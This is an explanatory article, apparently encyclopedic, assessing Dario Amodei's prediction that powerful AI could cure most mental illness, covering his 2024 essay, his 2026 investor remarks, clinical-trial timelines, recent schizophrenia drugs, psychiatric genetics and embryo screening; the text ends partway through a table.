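# Dario Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could cure most mental illness

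## What Amodei predicted and how he has restated it

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), a long essay on what advanced AI could do for the world if things went well. One of its five main parts is about the mind. He predicted that AI would let biologists and neuroscientists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he called the "compressed 21st century", and guessed that this would be enough to cure or prevent most mental illness. Two years later, when Anthropic began selling shares to the public, he told investors that mental illness would be a thing of the past in under ten years. Below, "the 2024 forecast" refers to the October 2024 prediction and "the roadshow statement" refers to the remark to investors.

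Amodei has some training close to the subject. According to Roca News' *Big Tech's Doomsday Prophet*, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, where he studied the electrical activity of neural circuits, and then worked as a cancer researcher at Stanford. But Amodei wrote that he is "not an expert in psychiatric disease", that he spent his time in neuroscience building probes to study small groups of neurons, and that he had not followed the field closely in recent years. His experience is therefore much more relevant to the instruments he hopes AI will improve than to the illnesses themselves.

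### Powerful AI, and whether it exists yet

The 2024 forecast has no calendar date because its 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person could do working remotely at a computer, such as ordering laboratory materials or directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable humans. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

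By December 2026, AI models meet part of this. One of Amodei's examples is proving unsolved mathematical theorems, and they have now done this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

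Results on ordinary paid work are weaker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of results that reviewers judge at least as good as a human professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5% for the best agent. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, so the gap may close soon. But the model still falls short of a competent professional on more than half the projects, and Amodei's definition calls for a system that beats the best humans at all such work, so on a strict reading his 5 to 10 years have not begun.

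### Five guesses about the mind

Amodei expected progress from drugs and genetics, tools that read and alter neural activity, computational theories of the brain, and AI-assisted behavioural treatment. He drew five guesses from these and was more confident in some than in others.

Amodei's central prediction is that "most mental illness can probably be cured". He names post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and suspects that each is some mixture of faulty biochemistry and a high-level fault in the neural network. He does not say whether "most" refers to diagnoses or patients. Because a few common conditions account for a large share of the people who are ill, curing those conditions could cure most patients without curing most diagnoses.

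Amodei was much less sure about conditions he called "structural". His example was psychopathy, which some evidence links to smaller or less developed brain regions and which seems to be present from a young age. Some intellectual disabilities may be similar. Treatment would mean reshaping an adult brain, perhaps by temporarily returning it to a more plastic state. He was "very uncertain how possible this is" and offered only an instinct to be optimistic.

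Amodei writes that genetic prevention "seems possible". Most mental illness is partly heritable, and he thinks screening embryos will probably prevent most of it. He acknowledges the main difficulties, which are that many genes contribute to a psychiatric disorder, so parents who select against it might unknowingly select against good traits that go with it, and that screening for complex traits will be controversial.

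Amodei used his firmest wording for problems that doctors would not diagnose as illness. He wrote that quick tempers, poor focus, drowsiness and everyday anxiety "will also be solved", by new drugs or perhaps by targeted light or magnetic fields. He reasons that 20th-century researchers found many drugs that adjust mood and alertness, so there are probably many more to find. This prediction would be the hardest to check, because there is no agreed definition of what it would mean to solve irritability.

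Amodei's last guess is that ordinary experience "can be much better". People already have occasional moments of creative inspiration, compassion or meditative peace, and he thinks such moments could fill a larger part of their lives. He also thinks it is probably possible to improve cognitive functions across the board. He calls gains of this kind "cognitive and mental freedom" (cognitive freedom for short), that is, greater control over one's own mood, attention and experience.

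Amodei's general warnings apply to all five. He described a world in which everything goes right with AI, called his predictions guesses, and wrote that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong". Near the end he added, "I don't know if this world is realistic". He deliberately left out mind uploading, which means capturing the workings of a person's brain and running them as software. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within the 5 to 10 years. The forecast is therefore about living brains and treatments that doctors could give to patients.

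### What would count as a cure

Amodei words his central guess in three ways within a few paragraphs. He writes that most mental illness can probably be "cured", then that the diseases can be "very effectively treated", and in his summary that AI is likely to "vastly improve treatments for, or even cure, most mental illness". These are different outcomes, and evidence that one is near may be only weak evidence that the others are.

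Amodei's prediction can be judged by three standards. *Control* means that symptoms stay away or stay mild for as long as treatment continues, as when a person with schizophrenia hears no voices while taking a daily tablet. *Recovery* means that the person remains well for years after treatment stops, which is what most people mean by a cure. *Disappearance* means that the illness becomes rare or absent in the whole population, as happened with smallpox.

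"Very effectively treated" describes control, and "cured" describes recovery. Amodei's essay presents the disappearance of illness more as a hope than a forecast. In the part on physical disease, he hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or bubonic plague. But he also distinguished developing a cure from eradicating a disease, and guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. By that estimate, many people would still be ill at the end of that period, even if all their illnesses were curable.

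### From the essay to the share offering

Amodei repeated the idea on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He asked whether AI, once it could work alongside the best human scientists, might fit the medical progress of the whole century into five or ten years.

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He began by recalling the enormous advances he had suggested AI could bring to neuroscience and other fields. He then repeated his definition of powerful AI in full and wrote that such a system could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it might also be considerably further out.

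By the summer he sounded wary of medical promises altogether. On 15 August 2026 he wrote a long post on X about the public's distrust of AI, and Willison (2026) reproduced the central passage. Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring, and most people think it is deceptive", and that what would work "is actually curing cancer". He added that critics of the AI industry, his own company included, are on firmest ground when they complain that its grand promises remain unfulfilled. He admitted that the benefits had not arrived, but he reported that people think the promise deceptive without agreeing with them, so the post was only partly the confession that press accounts made it sound like. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, also reports that he pointed to "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine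 and vowed to make no empty promises until there were real accomplishments to show.

Less than three months later, Amodei repeated the promise and widened it in a video for investors, with which Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026. *Can AI cure cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his remarks. He named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He went on to say "if we do this right", but he was referring to a more general "age of miracles".

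The sentence is stronger than the 2024 forecast in nearly every respect. It drops "most" and replaces "probably" with "will", softened only by "I think". A relic of the past is something people no longer suffer from, so the phrase most naturally implies disappearance, which is the most demanding standard and the one Amodei had carefully distinguished from a cure.

Anthropic's founders were more guarded in their letter to investors, which Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, and Constantin both quote. They wrote that AI would be "potentially curing" a similar list of diseases, which runs from cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease to rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases but does not include mental illness. Amodei has also used examples from physical medicine on other occasions. Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei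 Spoke About His Father*, reported that on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke about his father and a treatment that came too late. In Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10* (2026), he names drug design and cancer genetics among the fields that powerful AI could speed up.

### The dates

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. Adding 5 to 10 years to 2026 gives 2031 to 2036. He gave the same range for physical diseases, which he imagined being beaten "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline.

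| Statement | Arrival of powerful AI | Resulting date for mental illness |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast | 2026 at the earliest | 2031 to 2036 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | 2027 to 2028 at the earliest | 2032 to 2038, if the same 5 to 10 years apply |
| Roadshow statement, 10 November 2026 | not mentioned | before 10 November 2036 |

The latest date in Amodei's prediction has barely moved in two years, but the roadshow statement no longer makes it depend on when powerful AI is built. Under the 2024 forecast, each year's delay in building powerful AI delays the cure by a year. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2028, the 2024 forecast would run to 2038. The roadshow statement would leave less than nine years, so a cure at the slow end of Amodei's own range would come too late.

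He has also argued for delaying powerful AI. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if it added "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and developers used that time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A delay of that length would take a year or two out of the decade in the roadshow statement. Amodei may now think powerful AI is so close that he hardly needs to state the condition, and speakers in promotional videos tend to leave out qualifications they would include in an essay. An investor who had seen only the video would not know about the condition.

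### A cure in a sales pitch

Doctors and scientists immediately objected to the timeline, while other critics objected to Amodei making the claims in a pitch for shares. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said that doing so reeks "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called the idea of curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy" and compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors. The comparison is loose, because Holmes misled people about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei openly made a forecast about what nobody can do yet.

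*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion, a price Constantin described as resting almost entirely on what the technology will do in future. Anyone selling shares at that price has reason to make that future sound bright. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found a similar slant in the prospectus, the formal document that describes the company to buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he judged that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

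Amodei anticipated this problem in 2024, when he explained why he and Anthropic seldom talked about the benefits of AI. He wrote that companies that do so "can come off like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. The phrase applies quite literally to a share offering.

Even so, he had published the forecast, at much greater length and with his reasoning, two years before Anthropic had any shares to sell to the public. A wish to please investors could well explain why he dropped the qualifications in November 2026, but it is a poor explanation of why he believes AI can cure mental illness.

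## The argument for a century of neuroscience in five to ten years

Amodei's reasons for the 2024 forecast have little to do with psychiatry. He worked out an argument about biology in general and then applied it to the brain. It runs as follows:

1. A small number of discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive most progress in biology.
2. A shortage of talented researchers limits how often these discoveries come, so powerful AI could make them come at least ten times faster.
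3. Experiments take some minimum time however clever the experimenter is, so even powerful AI could probably not fit a century of progress into one year.
4. Neuroscience advances in the same way as the rest of biology.
5. Without AI, scientists would probably learn to cure or prevent most mental illness within the next 100 years.
6. With AI, they could therefore do it in 5 to 10 years.

### Why discoveries might come ten times faster

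Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, and that together they account for more than half of the field's progress. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR (a technique for editing chosen genes in living organisms) and optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire or fall silent in response to light. At ten times the present rate, biologists would make 50 to 100 such discoveries in 5 to 10 years.

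The tenfold figure depends on what he calls the returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task speeds up with more or better thinking. He thinks the returns are high here because a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR occurs naturally in bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small and unfashionable, so money does not seem to be the main constraint. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

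This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The same people may succeed repeatedly because an early success brings them better equipment and students. The delay with CRISPR was also partly due to a lack of data. In 2005, researchers worked out that CRISPR was an immune system by comparing its sequences with large databases of viral genomes, which even cleverer scientists would not have had in 1990.

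### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei accepts that progress depends on more than intelligence. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots helps little once there are no planes left. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

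The first three matter most in the laboratory. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Biologists also lack data that isolates one effect from the thousands of other processes in a cell. These delays are why Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, because a fixed delay matters less over a longer period and AI could run many lines of research at once.

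He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits, for example by developing cell models that predict human responses better than today's animal tests. He answers the common complaint that AI can analyse data but cannot produce any by describing a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new instruments.

### From biology to the brain

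Amodei's evidence that neuroscience works the same way is mostly a list of tools. He cites optogenetics, which came from neuroscience, as well as CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. He also points out that scientists did not understand how neurons fire until the 1950s, so the field has advanced quickly.

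He also thinks neuroscience has an advantage over the rest of biology because AI systems are themselves networks of simple units that learn. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks compute their outputs, can experiment on them without cutting into an animal's brain. In one case, he writes, neuroscientists found a mechanism in mice that interpretability researchers had already found in AI systems.

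The comparison with biology is good for understanding brains but weaker for curing mental illness. CLARITY and expansion microscopy work on preserved tissue, and optogenetics requires putting a foreign gene into neurons. Psychiatrists usually have to rely on what patients say and do, whereas cancer researchers can remove a tumour and study it. Mice can't report symptoms such as hearing voices. So the shortage of clean data that Amodei describes in biology is probably worse in psychiatry, and more intelligence will help less until someone builds better instruments for living human brains.

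### Was psychiatry on course for a cure?

Much of the argument depends on the claim that unaided science would cure most mental illness within a century, because AI can only speed up progress that scientists would otherwise have made. Amodei supports the equivalent claim for cancer by pointing out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. If that continued for 100 years, the death rate would fall by 87%, since 0.98 to the power of 100 is about 0.13. That is enough to count as "most", though the 95% reduction he considers possible would take nearly 150 years at the same pace.

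He gives no such trend for mental illness, and for depression, one of the most common conditions, there does not seem to be one. Johan Ormel and colleagues (2022), in *More treatment but no less depression*, asked why the share of people with depression has not fallen since the 1980s, although treatments have improved and far more people receive them. They tested seven explanations and found little evidence that a rise in new cases, or doctors mistaking ordinary distress for depression, had hidden a real improvement. They found strong evidence that published trials exaggerate how well treatments work, that treatments work considerably less well in ordinary clinics than in trials, and that their benefits differ greatly between people with recurring depression and those who have a single episode.

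Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 2002 to 2015, was similarly disappointed. In a 2017 interview with *Wired*, he said he had spent 13 years pushing research on the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders, which he estimated had cost about $20 billion. The research had produced many impressive papers, but he did not think it had "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital admissions or recovery. NIMH's money paid for many talented people, and their discoveries did not improve patients' lives in the way Amodei's argument assumes. Insel's experience is therefore relevant even though Amodei expects progress to come from ingenuity rather than large budgets.

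Psychiatry's record is better over the full century. In 1926 psychiatrists had almost no effective drugs. Between 1949 and the late 1950s, doctors discovered that lithium calms mania and introduced the first antipsychotics and antidepressants. Chance played a large part, since the first antipsychotic came out of research on surgical anaesthesia and one of the first antidepressants was a tuberculosis drug. Psychiatry has also had at least one cure. General paresis, a form of insanity that filled many asylum beds, turned out to be a late stage of syphilis, and penicillin nearly eliminated it in rich countries. Researchers had found the bacterium in patients' brains in 1913, about 30 years before doctors had penicillin.

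A century is a long time, so Amodei's guess could still be right. But it rests on the hope that schizophrenia or depression will turn out to have causes that doctors can find and remove, as general paresis did. He can extrapolate from past progress on cancer because death rates are already falling. Over the last 40 years, more people have been treated for depression, but it has not become less common, so speeding up that trend tenfold would get more people into treatment without reducing the number who are depressed.

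### How long one round of research takes

Even if the cures are there to find, researchers have to test them. A new treatment goes through laboratory research and then trials in people, and AI speeds up the laboratory work much more than the trials. The time for one full attempt is roughly:

years per round = laboratory years ÷ speed-up + years of human testing

Suppose laboratory work on a treatment takes 10 years today, AI makes it ten times faster, and human testing takes 7 years. One round of laboratory work and testing then takes 1 + 7 = 8 years. If researchers need the results of the first trial to design a better treatment, the second round cannot start until the first is over, so the two rounds take 16 years.

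Amodei assumes that testing a drug that works really well takes about one year from start to finish, and that "a few tries" will be needed. By his figure, each round takes 2 years, so five rounds would fit into a decade.

| Laboratory speed-up | Years of human testing | One round | Two dependent rounds | Three dependent rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17 years | 34 years | 51 years |
| Tenfold | 7 | 8 years | 16 years | 24 years |
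| Tenfold | 3 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Tenfold | 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |

Most of the dispute is therefore about human trials. Speeding up laboratory work a hundredfold instead of tenfold would save less than a year per round, whereas cutting human trials from seven years to three would save four.

Seven years is a fair estimate of how long trials now take. According to figures published by OpenAI, they took 89.8 months on average in 2014 to 2018, or about seven and a half years, up from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013. Amodei blames part of the delay on bureaucracy. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 over a period in which trials grew longer. Abolishing the review would now save less than a year, though the FDA also influences how long trials last through the evidence it asks for.

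Running many trials at once would help with failures. OpenAI also reports that only 7.9% of drugs entering the first phase of human trials reach approval. If every drug had that chance independently, a company that tested 28 at once would have a 90% chance of at least one success. But parallel trials would help less if the drugs were built on the same mistaken theory of depression, because they would tend to fail together, and researchers would learn of the mistake only when the trials ended.

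### Large effects and small trials

Amodei's best reply is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance, and regulators have to weigh that benefit against side effects. He expects AI to produce drugs whose benefits are clear without a huge study, and he cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

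The statistics support him on the number of patients. Effect size is the difference between treated and untreated groups, measured in standard deviations. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is:

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ effect size²

The 16 comes from the usual standards for trials, which allow a 5% risk of a false positive and require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial needs about 178 patients per group at an effect size of 0.3 and 16 at an effect size of 1.0, or about one-eleventh as many.

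Small trials can enroll patients faster, but they still have to follow each patient for just as long. Someone whose depression lifts in a week may relapse a year later, however large the treatment's initial effect. If a cure means staying well for years after treatment stops, a trial has to last for years to show it. COVID-19 vaccines were easier to test because in a pandemic researchers could count infections within weeks.

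Showing that a drug is safe also takes time and many patients. If 16 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Under ICH E1, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators adopted in the 1990s, developers of drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening normally need about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. Regulators may accept fewer for a severe illness with no good treatment. Even so, Amodei's one year looks too short to show that a psychiatric cure lasts. Three years would be more plausible for a spectacular drug, and would leave room in a decade for two rounds, with the second depending on the first.

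### The objections from medicine

Most of the experts who rejected the roadshow statement objected to its timing. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, called randomized human proof "the long pole in the tent". Ricks described the map of biology as "still largely a blank page" and expected "steady and incremental" progress. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible". Marcus argues that biologists lack the data and that nobody can shorten trials enough.

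Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, explicitly included mental illness when he called the timeline impossible, according to Constantin. *MIT Technology Review* did the same in "Here's how AI is hijacking the drug industry from the inside" (December 2026). According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026), the magazine argued that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip.

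Seven years of testing does not by itself rule out a cure within ten, but it leaves researchers about three years to find the drug and no time for a second attempt. With luck, that might be enough for one drug, but Amodei's list includes conditions from addiction to schizophrenia, and researchers would have to succeed on nearly the first try for most of them. The objection is weaker for talking therapies, which do not need drug approval.

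Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed as nonsense a different claim, Amodei's September remark that curing most human diseases in 5 to 10 years was possible. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported this five days before the roadshow, in *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026). Leiden said Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced an effective drug. This result is informative about recent AI, but Amodei's argument concerns systems that run the research themselves.

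Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the best-known scientist on Amodei's side. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, quote him as telling *60 Minutes* in 2025 that curing all disease may be within reach "within the next decade or so". In the same interview, he said that designing a drug takes about ten years and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. He compared this to protein structures, which took researchers years to work out one at a time until DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted some 200 million. His case for faster design is strong, but seven years of testing would remain even if design took no time.

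Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gives a more modest estimate. According to The Decoder, he thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. His estimate of seven or eight years is close to the 8 years in the table for a tenfold laboratory speed-up with unchanged trials.

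### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

The most encouraging result for Amodei came in September 2026, when Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). If it proves useful, it will be the kind of tool he expects AI to help discover more often. One possible example cannot establish a tenfold increase in the rate of such discoveries, but several more in the next year or two would be strong evidence for it.

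AI has also shortened some laboratory work. In November, 金融界 reported that Claude had helped researchers cut the time needed to purify a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes, which suggests that today's laboratory procedures shouldn't be treated as fixed. According to Fortune (2026), scientists at the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using Claude agents for the analysis and coordination that can stretch research projects into years.

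Anthropic has also begun developing drugs. The Decoder describes its programmes as early, preclinical work on neglected diseases. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, which is developing a treatment for a rare inherited muscle disease. Mithril had one full-time employee, who used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that the company went from an idea to its first results in mice in under 18 months. Four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

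That is fast for such a small company. But the disease comes from faults in a single known gene, so the researchers knew what to repair and could breed mice with the same fault. Researchers have no such starting point for most mental illness.

There has been much less progress in human trials. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, had no drug in human trials in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It raised $5 billion in November and, as Newsroom America reports, had still not begun any trials by December. The 2024 forecast could still hold, because its 5 to 10 years start only once powerful AI exists. The lack of trials matters more for the roadshow statement, which has a fixed deadline. If testing takes seven years, drugs that cure mental illness would have to enter human trials by November 2029 to meet that deadline.

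## Drugs, genetics and brain circuits

Amodei expects AI to help invent many more drugs that act on the brain's chemistry. Two recent schizophrenia drugs that broke with the usual approach give some idea of how hard that will be. One reached patients in 2024, but the other, which researchers found with the help of machine learning, failed in its final trials.

### A new mechanism after 50 years

Since the 1950s, antipsychotics have worked mainly by blocking D2 receptors, proteins through which the chemical dopamine acts on neurons. In September 2024 the FDA approved xanomeline-trospium, sold as Cobenfy, which according to Psychiatric Times (2025) was the first schizophrenia drug with a new mechanism in more than 50 years. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to a different chemical, acetylcholine. It eased psychosis in trials in the 1990s, but it upset patients' stomachs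 so badly that its developers gave up on it. Trospium, an existing bladder drug, blocks muscarinic receptors but barely enters the brain, so it reduces the side effects in the gut while xanomeline still acts on neurons in the brain.

This history supports Amodei's view that many discoveries could have come earlier. Both ingredients existed for years before anyone combined them, and a system that had read the whole medical literature might have suggested the combination much sooner.

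In *Efficacy of xanomeline and trospium chloride in schizophrenia*, Kaul, Sawchak and colleagues (2024) pooled three five-week trials with 640 patients. Several of them worked for the drug's maker, Bristol Myers Squibb. Doctors rated symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210, and patients began at about 97. Scores fell by 19.4 points on the drug and 9.6 on placebo, an effect size of 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug would improve more than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

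That is good by the standards of psychiatry. *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, gives 0.38 to 0.50 for standard antipsychotics, though no published trial compares them directly with the new drug. But the new drug is far from a cure, since after five weeks doctors rated 64% of the patients they assessed on it as at least moderately ill.

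Later results have been mixed. In April 2025 the drug missed its main goal in ARISE, a six-week trial that added it to the antipsychotics of patients who still had symptoms, as Clinical Trials Arena reported. One failed trial isn't conclusive, but it counts against the hope that doctors could reach a cure by combining several moderately good drugs. The evidence on memory and attention, which older drugs do little to improve, is also uncertain. *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia*, another 2026 review, describes only a trend towards improvement across all patients. The effect size was 0.81 in those with the worst impairments, but researchers selected that group for analysis after the trials.

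Bristol Myers Squibb is also testing the drug for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. It has postponed the results from 2026 to 2027 because patients are enrolling slowly and too few have relapsed in one trial, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bristol Myers delays Cobenfy Alzheimer's psychosis readout again amid another quarterly beat*. More intelligence could help with enrolment but can't make patients relapse sooner.

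### The drug that worked in mice

Researchers at PsychoGenics and a subsidiary of the Japanese company Sumitomo Pharma discovered ulotaront using SmartCube. This system records how mice behave after receiving a compound and uses machine learning to compare their behavior with that of mice on known psychiatric drugs. The researchers looked for compounds that made mice behave as though they were on an antipsychotic but did not block D2 receptors. Achtyes, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ulotaront* that this search did not start from a theory of schizophrenia. Ulotaront turned out to act mainly on another receptor, TAAR1. In a four-week trial with 245 patients, it had an effect size of 0.45, and the FDA gave it a designation reserved for especially promising drugs.

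Two larger trials, DIAMOND 1 and DIAMOND 2, then failed. Otsuka, Sumitomo's partner, announced the results in 2023:

| Trials | Fall in symptom score on the drug | Fall on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Xanomeline-trospium, three trials pooled | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Ulotaront 75 mg, DIAMOND 1 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| Ulotaront 100 mg, DIAMOND 2 | 18.1 | 14.3 |

In DIAMOND 1, patients on ulotaront improved as much as patients on xanomeline-trospium, but so did patients on dummy pills. Improvement on a dummy pill is called the placebo response. Hope and extra attention from staff contribute to it. People also tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Doctors may also exaggerate a patient's symptoms at the start so that the patient qualifies.

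Sumitomo and Otsuka argued that the placebo response had hidden a real benefit of ulotaront, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had probably increased that response. That is possible, but a trial of ralmitaront, another drug that acts on TAAR1, gives a reason for doubt. Patients in that trial who took risperidone, an ordinary antipsychotic, did clearly better than those who took ralmitaront, so the trial could evidently detect a drug that worked. However, ralmitaront activates the receptor only partially, so ulotaront might still be better.

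*Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonism for psychosis* (Siafis, Chiocchia and colleagues, 2024) combined the results for both drugs. Across four trials with 1,291 patients, the effect size was 0.15, and the margin of error included zero. In animals, drugs of this class had an effect size of 1.01. The animal experiments mostly measured how well a drug calmed rodents that researchers had made abnormally restless. The test is popular because existing antipsychotics also calm these rodents, but restlessness in rodents is a poor model of human delusions.

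Machine learning helped where data was plentiful. It found a compound that resembled an antipsychotic in mice, as intended, but the mouse data could not show whether the resemblance would hold in patients. A far more intelligent system might have done little better with the same data. To do much better, it would need better evidence from people, or the more predictive laboratory models that Amodei hopes AI will help build.

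The placebo response can obscure a modest improvement much more easily than a cure. Someone with no symptoms scores 30 on the scale. A drug that lowered patients' scores from 97 to 40 would be easy to distinguish from a placebo that lowered them by 19 points.

Drugs that AI helped to design have not yet come close to curing most mental illness. In 2020 Sumitomo and the British company Exscientia began testing DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that they presented as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after the first phase. Regulators have not yet approved any AI-designed drug for a mental illness.

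### What the genes explain

Starting from the causes of illness in people might be a better way to choose drugs, and genetics provides some clues to those causes. In a genome-wide association study, researchers search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a condition. *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (Trubetskoy et al., 2022) compared 76,755 people who had schizophrenia with 243,649 who did not, and linked the illness to 287 regions of the genome. For depression, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium (2025) reported 697 associations from a study of more than five million people, 688,808 of whom had the condition.

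Each variant has a tiny effect, so researchers add up the effects into a polygenic score, an estimate of a person's inherited risk. The schizophrenia score explained about 7% of the variation in people's underlying risk, and the depression score at most about 6%. Twin studies suggest that inheritance accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in schizophrenia and nearly 40% in depression, so the scores still leave out most of the inherited risk. Larger studies will find more of it, but all the common variants together seem to account for only about 24% of the variation in schizophrenia, which limits how accurate a score based on them can become.

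A genetic variant that barely changes anyone's risk can still point to a useful drug. One of the genome regions linked to schizophrenia contains the gene for the D2 receptor, which antipsychotics already block. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that, across all areas of medicine, drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to make it through human trials as those without it. Identifying drug targets is probably the most useful thing psychiatric genetics can offer within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

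### Choosing between embryos

Amodei puts more weight on embryo screening, which he expects to prevent most mental illness. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and some American companies already calculate polygenic scores for those embryos.

Suppose a couple has five embryos and picks the one with the lowest genetic risk score for schizophrenia, which affects about 1% of people. In a standard model, everyone has some underlying liability to the illness, liability follows a bell curve, and the 1% with the highest liability fall ill. The threshold for illness is therefore 2.33 standard deviations above average.

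If the score explains 7.3% of the variation in liability, about half of that is variation between siblings. The scores of the couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.073 ÷ 2), or 0.19. The lowest of five values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so choosing that embryo lowers the child's expected liability by 1.16 × 0.19 = 0.22. This puts the child's expected liability about 2.55 standard deviations below the threshold, and the risk of schizophrenia falls to about 0.5%.

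The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Condition and score | Usual lifetime risk | Risk after choosing from five embryos | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, present score (7.3% of variation) | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5 percentage points |
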